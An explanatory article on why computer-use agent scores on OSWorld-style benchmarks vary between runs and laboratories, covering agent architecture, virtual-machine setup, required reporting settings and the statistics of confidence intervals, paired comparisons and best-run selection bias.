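# Reproducibility of Computer-Use Agent Benchmarks That Rely on Closed Planner Models and Virtual Machines

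## How a computer-use agent gets its benchmark score

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a desktop computer by receiving screenshots and sending back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Developers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each result. The main score is usually the share of tasks the agent completed.

Such a measurement is difficult to repeat because much of the setup is outside the control of the people who report the score. Many leading agents depend on a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its owner's service. The tasks run on virtual machines, often dozens at a time, and every decision passes through servers that may be busy with other work. The model, the virtual machines, or the servers may change the score even when the agent's ability stays the same.

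### What OSWorld measures

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a popular desktop benchmark of 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor; 268 involve one application and 101 involve several. Human testers, who were students new to the software, completed about 72% of the tasks and took just under two minutes on the median task. The best AI system at the time completed about 12%. Eight tasks need a Google Drive account, and logging in from a test machine often fails. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains the benchmark, therefore says on its *OSWorld* page that it also accepts results on the other 361 tasks.

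Each task consists of an instruction, the setup steps for the starting state, and an evaluator, which is a script that inspects the final state of the machine and scores the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, quotes one instruction: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." For this task, the machine starts with the presentation already open. Xie and colleagues wanted situations like this because people often ask for help in the middle of a job. They prepared 302 different starting states. To create one, the software restores a saved copy of a clean machine, downloads the task's files and opens the right windows.

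The agent then works until it declares the task finished, declares it impossible or runs out of steps. The evaluation script runs only after that. According to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, the script may first save an open file or do some other cleanup. It then extracts the relevant evidence, such as the finished spreadsheet, usually compares it with a reference, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The score does not depend on how the agent did the task, so an agent that copies the slides with a Python script scores the same as one that clicks through the menus. Thirty tasks ask for something the software cannot do, and the agent scores 1 on these only if its last action is to declare failure. The evaluation scripts can also be wrong, and Epoch AI judged that about a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors.

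In July 2025, XLANG Lab launched OSWorld-Verified, an upgrade of OSWorld. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent about two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. By August 2026, the top score on the leaderboard of results verified by XLANG Lab was 90.2%, according to the copy on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a separate set of 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and each task has an average of 27 scoring checkpoints. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

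### The parts of an agent

The planner model reads the task and the screen and chooses the next action. The harness is the software that prompts the planner, translates its replies into actions and keeps the history. A planner can correctly choose to press the Save button and still give coordinates that miss it. Xie and colleagues found this kind of failure throughout their 2024 results. Many agents therefore add a grounding model, which turns a description of the target, such as "the Save button", into screen coordinates.

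Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025) built a typical two-part agent in *GTA1*. They used o3 or GPT-5, both closed OpenAI models, as the planner, and trained and released their own grounding models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Anyone can download the grounding models and keep them unchanged for years, but the planner runs only on OpenAI's service, for as long as OpenAI chooses to offer it.

In other agents, a single model both chooses each action and locates its target on the screen. Savarese and colleagues call these native agents and give OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use as examples. A native agent has one fewer component that can vary, but if its model is closed, the harness is the only part of the agent that the tester has.

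### One step, in order

When a two-part agent attempts the slide-copying task, the harness first captures a screenshot, normally 1920 by 1080 pixels. Some teams also collect the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. According to OSWorld's documentation, collecting the tree takes about ten seconds per observation on average, so the choice of input also changes the timing of the whole task.

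The harness then sends the instruction, the history and the screenshot to the planner. The amount of history is configurable; Xie and colleagues kept the last three observations and actions. The planner's reply contains a short command, such as a click on "the last slide in the left-hand panel".

The planner's output varies by chance because a language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a list of weighted candidates. Xie and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the candidates' weights unchanged, while a lower temperature favours the most likely token. The output also depends on configuration. For example, many planners have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Unless the harness requests a model snapshot, which is a dated and fixed version, the owner may replace the model behind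 the same name during an evaluation. Savarese and colleagues added another source of variation by having their planner write eight proposals at each step and a judge model pick one.

The harness then makes the grounding call, sending the description and the screenshot to the grounding model, which returns a point such as (143, 812). An error of a few pixels doesn't matter inside a large button, but it can make the agent click the wrong button when two small ones are close together. Keystrokes need no coordinates, so the harness skips this call for them.

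The harness turns the point into a mouse command, the virtual machine executes it, and the harness waits a fixed time before taking the next screenshot. OSWorld's example commands set this wait to 3 seconds. The documentation calls it a critical parameter, since a screenshot taken too early shows the old screen, and the planner then reacts as if the click had failed. The wait needed depends on the machine, the website and the network, and can be longer when the server is busy.

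The loop repeats with each new screenshot, up to the step limit, which is the largest number of actions or model turns the agent may take on one task. Small differences between attempts tend to grow. If one attempt opens the wrong menu at the third step, every later screenshot differs from those of the other attempts. Savarese and colleagues point out that desktop actions often have irreversible effects, so the agent cannot simply try a series of actions and then undo them.

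### The machines underneath

An environment is the virtual machine, with its applications and files, in which the agent works on one task. A virtual machine is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system and disk. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs, but it is lighter than a virtual machine because it shares its host's operating system.

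OSWorld's Docker version runs a virtual machine inside a container. Docker, a common container system, starts the container, in which a program named QEMU boots a full Ubuntu desktop from a disk image. The example in OSWorld's *Docker* instructions gives this desktop 8 processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 64 GB of disk. The instructions also recommend KVM, a Linux feature that makes virtual machines much faster by giving them direct use of the processor.

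A full evaluation on one machine could take more than ten hours, so teams run environments in parallel, each on a different task. XLANG Lab ran 8 or 16 on one server under Docker and later up to 50 on Amazon's cloud. Sixteen desktops of the size in the Docker example would need 128 cores and 128 GB of memory. On a smaller server, the desktops have to share what is available and may respond more slowly. XLANG Lab described a situation where "machine performance correlates with evaluation results" as seemingly absurd.

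The models also need machines to run on. Savarese and colleagues ran 48 environments against eight served copies of their grounding model, or six environments per copy. Identical copies that serve requests in parallel are called replicas. Typically, a load balancer forwards each request to one replica, often the least busy, so two successive clicks in one task may come from different replicas. A team that runs its own grounding model can check that all the replicas have the same weights and software, but outsiders normally don't know how many replicas a closed planner has or what runs on them.

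### Three questions about reproducibility

A run is one pass of one agent over the whole task set. When a team repeats a run with the same agent and settings, the score can change, and the spread of these scores is called run-to-run variation. Random sampling in the planner is enough to cause some variation, even when the code and machines are identical.

Another team running the same code faces further obstacles because its hardware, accounts and network location are different. According to OSWorld's instructions, some tasks fail without the right Google account or proxy (a relay that gives the test machine a different internet address). Such failures are infrastructure errors, which lower the score even though they come from the machines, network or services rather than the agent's decisions.

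Leaderboard readers mostly care whether the ranking would hold under a different setup. In *OSWorld 2.0*, with several actions allowed per turn, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. On the partial score, which gives credit for individual checkpoints, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, 49.5% to 48.9%. That second gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, but Claude's clear lead disappeared when only the metric changed.

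The answers to these questions can differ. A team with a slow server may get nearly the same low score on every run, even though other teams can't reproduce it. Two agents 30 points apart will probably stay in the same order after changes that would change the order of agents 2 points apart.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering work on simulated power grids, treats the task as deterministic and the agent as probabilistic. For a given sequence of actions, the simulator and scoring code should always return the same verdict, but sampling, updates to hosted models and the timing of tool calls can all change what the agent does. The paper therefore calls an agent's result reproducible when repeated independent runs give "statistically stable values of the declared metrics, rather than identical transcripts" (full records of what the agent wrote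 and did). In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to repair a faulty model of a solar plant. It succeeded in nine sessions out of ten, with a median of two edits, and occasionally used all five edits allowed. Another laboratory repeating the test should expect a similar success rate, but not necessarily the same edits.

This is the practical standard for desktop agents too, although the definition gives no figure for how much stability is enough. It is also harder to separate a fixed task from a variable agent on a desktop than in a simulator, because chance can change the starting state before the agent's first action. XLANG Lab describes a task whose setup script presses the down-arrow key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If LibreOffice is still loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else, and the agent starts from a state that the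 evaluator was not designed for.

### The settings behind one score

Some recent work treats the settings as part of the result. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a data-science benchmark built on OSWorld, fixes and logs the action space, observation type, screen resolution, delay, time and step limits, and sampling settings for every run. Epoch AI records the reasoning setting, tool setting, step budget, and estimated cost with each OSWorld 2.0 score.

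*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) shows why a long list is useful. It reports a result on the official June release of OSWorld 2.0, so the tasks match those of the original paper. But OSWorld 2.0 also needs one model to judge results, which decides about 12% of the total score, and another to answer the agent's questions as the user. The original runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used qwen3.7-plus, in the same configuration as the agent under test. That agent could also issue shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) directly. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion on the August release. It notes that modified tasks and grading rule out a direct comparison with official rows.

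Suppose a laboratory reports that Heron, a hypothetical two-part agent, scores 61.5% on OSWorld-Verified. This is the mean of three runs, in which Heron completed 219, 222 and 225 of 361 tasks. If the laboratory had included the eight Google Drive tasks and Heron had failed them all, the score would have been 60.2%. A second laboratory would need the following to repeat the measurement.

| Setting | Heron | Values in published work |
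| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark release | OSWorld-Verified, code of 3 August 2026 | v2026.06.24 in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Tasks counted | 361, without Google Drive | 369 in Xie and colleagues |
| Planner model | Closed model, snapshot of 14 May 2026 | o3 or GPT-5 in Savarese and colleagues |
| Planner sampling | Temperature 1.0, at most 16,000 tokens per reply | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 in Xie and colleagues |
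| Reasoning effort | High | Highest level for most models in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Grounding model | Open model, 7 billion parameters, named weights file | 7 or 32 billion in Savarese and colleagues |
| Harness | Published code and prompts, last three screenshots kept, one action per turn | One or several actions per turn in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Proposals per step | 1 | 8, plus a judge, in Savarese and colleagues |
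| Observation | Screenshot, 1920 × 1080 | Also the accessibility tree in Xie and colleagues |
| Allowed actions | Mouse and keyboard | Also shell commands in *LongHorizon-Harness* |
| Step limit | 100 | 15 in Xie and colleagues, 500 in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Wait after each action | 3 seconds | 3 seconds in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Time limit per task | 60 minutes | Fixed and logged in *DSAgentBench* |
| Virtual machine | Named Ubuntu image, 4 cores, 8 GB of memory | 8 cores, 8 GB in OSWorld's Docker example |
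| Host | One 64-core server, Docker with KVM | Amazon t3.2xlarge machines or larger in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Parallel environments | 16 | 48 in Savarese and colleagues |
| Model servers | 4 grounding replicas, named serving software; planner's servers unknown | 8 grounding replicas in Savarese and colleagues |
| Network | Frankfurt, proxy on | Amazon's us-east-1 region, residential proxy in *OSWorld 2.0* |
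| Evaluator | Unmodified scripts, no judge model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Infrastructure errors | One retry after a machine crash, all retries counted | |
| Metric | Mean task score | Full and partial completion in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Runs and dates | 3 runs, 4 to 6 August 2026 | 10 runs per model in Zhang and colleagues |

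## How large a score difference chance alone can produce

The three runs of Heron, the hypothetical agent above, differed by up to 1.7 points although no setting changed. Such a score depends by chance on which tasks the benchmark includes and on whether, in a given run, the agent succeeds at tasks it can do only some of the time. Benchmark papers often quantify neither effect. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for agents that curate fruit-fly research, lists OSWorld among several influential benchmarks that report scores without confidence intervals.

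### The choice of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. If each of n tasks scores 0 or 1 and the agent completes a share p of them, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that their Agent S3, with GPT-5 as the planner, scored 62.6% on 361 OSWorld tasks. The standard error of that score is √(0.626 × 0.374 / 361), or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, is 57.6% to 67.6%. A score of 50% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 would have a standard error of about 4.8 points and an interval of 41% to 59%. Halving the standard error requires four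 times as many tasks.

The simple interval fails when the score is near 0 or 100%. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed three of 108 tasks (2.8%), and the simple interval runs from an impossible −0.3% to 5.9%. In the simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), this method was among the least accurate, and the Wilson interval did better. The Wilson method in effect adds about four imaginary results, half of them successes. For Qwen, it gives an interval of 0.9% to 7.9%.

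All this assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which they aren't. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls random sampling a modelling assumption and notes that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The interval is therefore only a rough guide to how the agent would do on other desktop work.

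### The same tasks on another run

When a second laboratory repeats the benchmark, it uses the same tasks, so the choice of tasks cannot explain a different score. What matters now is how uncertain the agent is on each one. If its chance of completing task i is pᵢ, the variance of that result is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero when success or failure is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.25, for a coin flip. If the results are independent of each other, the standard deviation of the score from run to run is

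√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

Suppose an agent always completes 195 of the 361 tasks, always fails 105, and completes each of the other 61 half the time. Its average score is 62.5%. Those 61 tasks contribute a variance of 61 × 0.25 = 15.25, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9 tasks, or 1.1 points. Another agent with a 62.5% chance of completing every task would have the same average but a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and one run isn't enough to tell the two agents apart.

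Real agents are closer to the first case. *AgentLens* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran one agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

With one attempt per task, the standard error of 2.5 points already includes variation between runs. For the agent with 61 coin-flip tasks, the total variance is 6.5 (2.5 squared, before rounding), of which 5.3 comes from the choice of tasks and 1.2 from the run. Averaging ten runs cuts the 1.2 to about 0.1, but lowers the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.3 points. It makes the score on these 361 tasks much more precise, but only slightly improves the estimate of how well the agent does desktop work in general.

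*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how much a Sonnet model's scores varied on 87 tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task, so differences between repeats accounted for about 22% of the total. The other 78%, the share due to differences between tasks, is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends as a standard measure of how stable an evaluation is.

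Miller advises against lowering the planner's temperature to remove run-to-run variation. Suppose a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which rerunning the benchmark cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

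### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose Egret, another hypothetical agent, completes 235 of the 361 tasks in one run and Heron completes 222. The gap is 3.6 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is −3.4 to 10.6 points, so on this analysis Egret's lead could easily be due to chance.

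But much of that uncertainty comes from whether the benchmark's tasks happened to be easy or hard, and both agents attempted the same tasks. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two scores on each task and computing the standard error of those differences. Tasks that both agents completed, or both failed, give a difference of zero. If Egret alone completed b tasks and Heron alone completed c, the standard error of a small gap is roughly √(b + c) / n.

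Suppose Egret completed 25 tasks that Heron failed, and Heron completed 12 that Egret failed. The standard error is √37 / 361, or 1.7 points, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 6.9 points, so Egret's lead is hard to attribute to chance. If the counts had been 45 and 32, the gap would still have been 13 tasks, but the standard error would have been 2.4 points and the interval would have included zero. The published averages are identical in both cases, so outsiders can distinguish them only if both laboratories release task-by-task results.

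In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used paired tests of this kind on OSWorld. They ran each task three times and counted how many tasks moved into the group that the agent solved every time and how many moved out. McNemar's test compares these two counts, b and c, through (b − c)² / (b + c), which must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it also reflects a change from one success in three to two. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to what the agent saw, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell from 70.2% to 67.5%. This drop was significant in the paired tests, but probably would not have been in an unpaired comparison.

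Pairing removes only the variation from task difficulty that the two agents share. Two runs of the agent with 61 coin-flip tasks would still disagree on about 30 tasks, and their scores would typically differ by around 1.5 points. Small benchmarks also can't reliably detect small differences. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and do not vary between runs, detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five takes about 969 questions. By the same formula, 361 tasks can detect a difference of about 4.9 points, and 108 tasks can detect about 9 points. Run-to-run variation increases both of these minimum differences.

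### Picking the best run

A laboratory that runs its agent ten times and publishes the highest score will overstate the agent's average score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, if the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The overstatement is about 0.8 standard deviations for the best of three runs and about 1.9 for the best of twenty. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, an agent that averages 62.5% would have an expected best-of-ten score of roughly 64.2% by chance alone.

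In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Eleven of the configurations had scores consistent with a normal distribution. The best run was 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in one configuration (32.4% against 31.4%) and 1.8 above in another (26.4% against 23.9%).

Choosing the better of two setups has a similar effect. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested each model in two harnesses and reported the higher score. If the harnesses were equally good, this would raise the reported score by about 0.6 standard errors on average. The bias is probably small here because each score is based on three reruns per task and the same rule was applied to every model.

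A system can also raise its score by making several attempts at each task and choosing one. In the 2025 work by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, a judge model compared descriptions of ten attempts at each task and picked one without access to the evaluator's results. This raised the score of Agent S3 with GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9%. Because the judge is part of the agent, another laboratory that runs ten attempts per task should get a similar gain, whereas it should not expect to repeat a lucky run.

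### Success once, on average, or every time

Average success is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success chance p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. A task with a 50% success chance has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

Because p is unknown, researchers run each task m times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). If an agent solved a task in 6 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. Four of these groups contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%. Cubing 0.6 to estimate pass^3 gives 22%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method's estimates are too high on average.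 The benchmark's figure is the mean over all tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent had an average success rate of 34.4%, with a pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

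Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2026) found that on OSWorld, Agent S3 with GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. The outcome therefore varied on about 42% of tasks, which would be about 150 out of 361. Even if the agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, its overall score would vary by only about 1.7 points between runs. So an agent can have a fairly stable benchmark score and still be unreliable on many individual tasks.

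### When failures come together

The run-to-run formula assumes that a failure on one task does not make failure on another more likely. Parallel environments can break this assumption, because tasks that run at the same time share a server, a network connection and a route to the planner.

If infrastructure errors make 2% of tasks fail on average, and the errors are independent, a run of 361 tasks loses about seven, give or take three. If the tasks instead run in batches of 16 and an outage makes a whole batch fail, the average loss is the same, but almost two thirds of runs lose nothing and the rest lose 16 tasks or more. For an agent that otherwise completes 62.5% of its tasks, one outage removes about ten successes, or 2.8 points, which is more than twice the run-to-run spread from the 61 coin-flip tasks.

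The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives the variance of a yes-or-no measure as p(1 − p)/n times this factor. With 16 environments and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.5. The 361 tasks then carry as much information as 144 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.0 points. In larger groups, a correlation too small to notice is enough: with 50 environments, a ρ of 0.02 almost doubles the variance.

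Failures with a common cause occur in practice. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), cooperating research agents failed on 634 subtasks during one benchmark run. A single authentication error at the model gateway caused 56.6% of these failures, while the agents' own mistakes caused 5%. Accuracy was 76.0% on questions where no subagent failed and 47.7% where at least five did, although harder questions may also have used more subagents. *Taxi* (2026) describes a revoked credential that caused failures across many unrelated runs. The agents often found another way to finish, so the task results alone did not reveal the problem.

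Repeated runs of the same task also form a group and are easy to miscount as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Counting the 400 results as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct standard error for performance on the wider pool of tasks was 7.3 points. With the intraclass correlation of 0.78 measured above, ten runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.25 independent tasks.

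Miller's clustered standard errors estimate the effect of such groups directly from the scores, without a separate value for ρ. On one reading-comprehension test, they were three times as large as the simple standard errors. To apply them to outages, a laboratory has to record which tasks ran together. Rerunning the failed tasks removes the loss, but if a disappointing score made a rerun more likely, the laboratory could again end up reporting its best run. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, guards against this by choosing which runs to count by completion time and status, never by score. It replaced 215 runs that ended in API failures and 108 that were cancelled because of infrastructure problems.

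## What repeated runs of the same agent show

The formulas above give a run-to-run standard deviation between zero and about 2.5 points for a 361-task benchmark, depending on how many tasks the agent completes only some of the time. Finding where a real agent falls in that range requires rerunning it with the same settings. The largest experiment of this kind used coding agents.

### Sixty thousand coding attempts

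Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a real program and automated tests check the fix. They tested every combination of three models with downloadable weights (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), two harnesses (their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym) and two temperatures (zero and each model's recommended setting). They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

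The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so these gaps between the best and worst runs are roughly what ordinary variation would produce.

At temperature 0, the standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and three of the six were above 1.5, though in theory every run should be the same. Servers do not always compute the same numbers for the same input, and the difference can be enough to change a token. No configuration varied less at temperature 0 than at its recommended temperature. Some appeared to vary more, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so a rise such as the one from 0.7 to 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent could be chance.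 The effect on the average score was much clearer in one case, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The researchers ran two of the models on their own machines and reached Devstral-2 through the hosted service of its developer, Mistral. Devstral-2's standard deviations, 1.1 to 1.7 points, were similar to those of the other two. This is weak evidence that a hosted model isn't necessarily noisier than a local one, since it covers only one provider.

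At a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a team needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement four times out of five, according to the paper's calculations. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each agent, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes two.

### How two runs drift apart

Each token a language model generates depends on all the text before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the paired runs first differed at a median of the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. Both points are within the first 1% of the full record of an attempt.

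In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. The model then wrote that it would "search for the Paginator class" in one run and "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file whose location it had guessed, and later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, and later found the right place and completed the task.

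However, most early differences between runs do not change the result. In a typical set of five attempts, Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 49% of the tasks every time (pass^5 of 49.1%) and failed 24% every time (pass@5 of 76.2%). The result was therefore the same in all five attempts on about 73% of tasks, even though the attempts almost certainly took different paths.

Desktop runs can also diverge because the screen differs between them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on OSWorld at temperature 0, using a computation method that keeps a server's other requests from affecting a reply. Identical input should therefore have produced identical output. Even so, OpenCUA completed an average of 25.9% of tasks over three runs but only 18.0% in all three. The figures were 29.0% and 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, and 29.3% and 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. If nothing had varied,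 each model's two figures would have been equal.

OpenCUA's gap was 10.1 points with ordinary sampling and 7.9 points without random sampling, so most of its inconsistency remained. The most likely source is the desktop, where a clock, a half-loaded window or a changed web page can alter the screenshot.

### Desktop agents run several times

Yutori's published copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard has columns for the number of runs and their standard deviation. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds a more detailed experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a closed OpenAI model. The last column of the table below gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying standard deviation, assuming normally distributed scores.

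| Agent | Tasks | Runs | Mean score | Standard deviation, points | 95% interval, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 361 | 10 | 62.6% | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 361 | 5 | 66.0% | 1.1 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B preview, 100 steps | 361 or 369 | 3 | 45.0% | 0.9 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| OpenCUA-32B, 100 steps | 361 or 369 | 3 | 34.8% | 0.8 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
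| OpenCUA-7B, 100 steps | 361 or 369 | 3 | 26.6% | 0.4 | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 361 or 369 | 2 | 80.4% | 2.2 | No useful upper limit |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 50 | 5 | 90.8% | 1.8 | 1.1 to 5.1 |

Two or three runs give only a very imprecise estimate of how much an agent's score varies. For example, OpenCUA-7B's standard deviation of 0.4 points doesn't show that its scores vary less than Agent S3's. The leaderboard has seven three-run results for OpenCUA models at various step limits, with standard deviations from 0.4 to 1.4 points. If the true standard deviation is the same for all seven, the combined estimate is about 0.9 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 1.4.

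Agent S3's standard deviation with GPT-5 is equivalent to 5.4 of the benchmark's 361 tasks, which is a variance of about 29. A task with a 50% chance of success contributes 0.25 to the variance, so it would take about 117 such tasks, almost a third of the benchmark, to produce this much variation if the agent's results on all the others never changed.

The real number of unstable tasks should be higher than the estimate of 117, because many succeed much more or much less than half the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega et al. (2025) report that 159 tasks had at least one success and one failure in ten runs. To produce the same variance as 117 coin-flip tasks, these tasks would need success chances of around one in four or three in four. The direct count is also more reliable than the estimate, which depends on an uncertain standard deviation. Given that uncertainty, the number of coin-flip tasks could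 be as low as 55 or as high as an impossible value above the total number of tasks in the benchmark.

### GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 tasks

Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times at low reasoning effort in OpenAI's Codex harness. They kept the prompt and the 500-step limit the same and changed only the seed (a number that initialises random choices). The first run scored 87.62%, and the other four each scored 91.62%.

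The agent completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. The first run scored four points lower than the others, which is two tasks out of 50, so the agent must have failed both unstable tasks in that run. Two independent failures would fall in the same run one time in five, so this is not good evidence of a common cause. Each of the other 48 tasks received the same score in every run, including any partial credit.

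Astra's standard deviation was 1.8 points on this benchmark, where one task is worth 2 points. Agent S3's was 1.5 points on the full 361-task benchmark, where one task is worth 0.28 points. Measured in tasks, Astra varied by 0.9 and Agent S3 by 5.4. With the same rate of instability on 361 tasks, Astra's standard deviation would be about 0.7 points, lower than Agent S3's.

The test conditions also favoured stable results. Aggarwal and colleagues drew the 50 tasks from the 295 left after they screened OSWorld for tasks that depend on the internet. They ran every task on the same cloud setup and retried infrastructure failures. The experiment can't separate the effect of these precautions from the effect of a stronger model.

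Astra's actions varied more between runs than its results did. In a task to clean up movie titles in a spreadsheet, all five runs earned full credit but took seven, six, five, six and two rounds of actions. The longest run entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds, while the shortest applied one formula to the whole column and took 40 seconds.

In another five runs, the researchers used a faster system that returned screenshots almost immediately, sometimes before the application had updated. The average score was almost the same, at 90.4%, but the number of tasks whose scores varied between runs rose from two to five.

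### Which tasks change

The share of unstable tasks ranges from 4% for Astra to about 44% for Agent S3 with GPT-5, although ten runs give a task more chances to vary than five. In *AgentLens*, half the tasks were unstable, but the study used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, chosen because it was likely to expose variation. The model ran on the researchers' own servers, so no outside provider could have changed it. The benchmark's quality index, which combines the pass-or-fail check with other ratings, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points around a mean of 67.28. The pass-or-fail check accounted for 60.5% of the variance.

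*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* compares several models on the same 50 repeated tasks. Scores changed on 18% of tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady, so instability depends on the agent as well as the task. The average score changed very little because gains and losses cancelled out. Tasks with a recorded success tended to score lower when repeated, and those with a recorded failure tended to score higher. A team that reran only its failures would therefore see an improvement even if the agent had not changed.

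Ambiguous instructions are one possible reason for unstable results. One OSWorld instruction is "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could apply to the open document or to all future documents. The evaluator accepts only the second meaning. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions to state what the evaluators check, the share of tasks that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

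But its average success also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%, so the gap between the two measures shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. The gap fell from 9.0 to 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but grew from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi K2.5. Clearer instructions made all three agents more successful but did not make all of them more consistent.

### A standard deviation of 0.0

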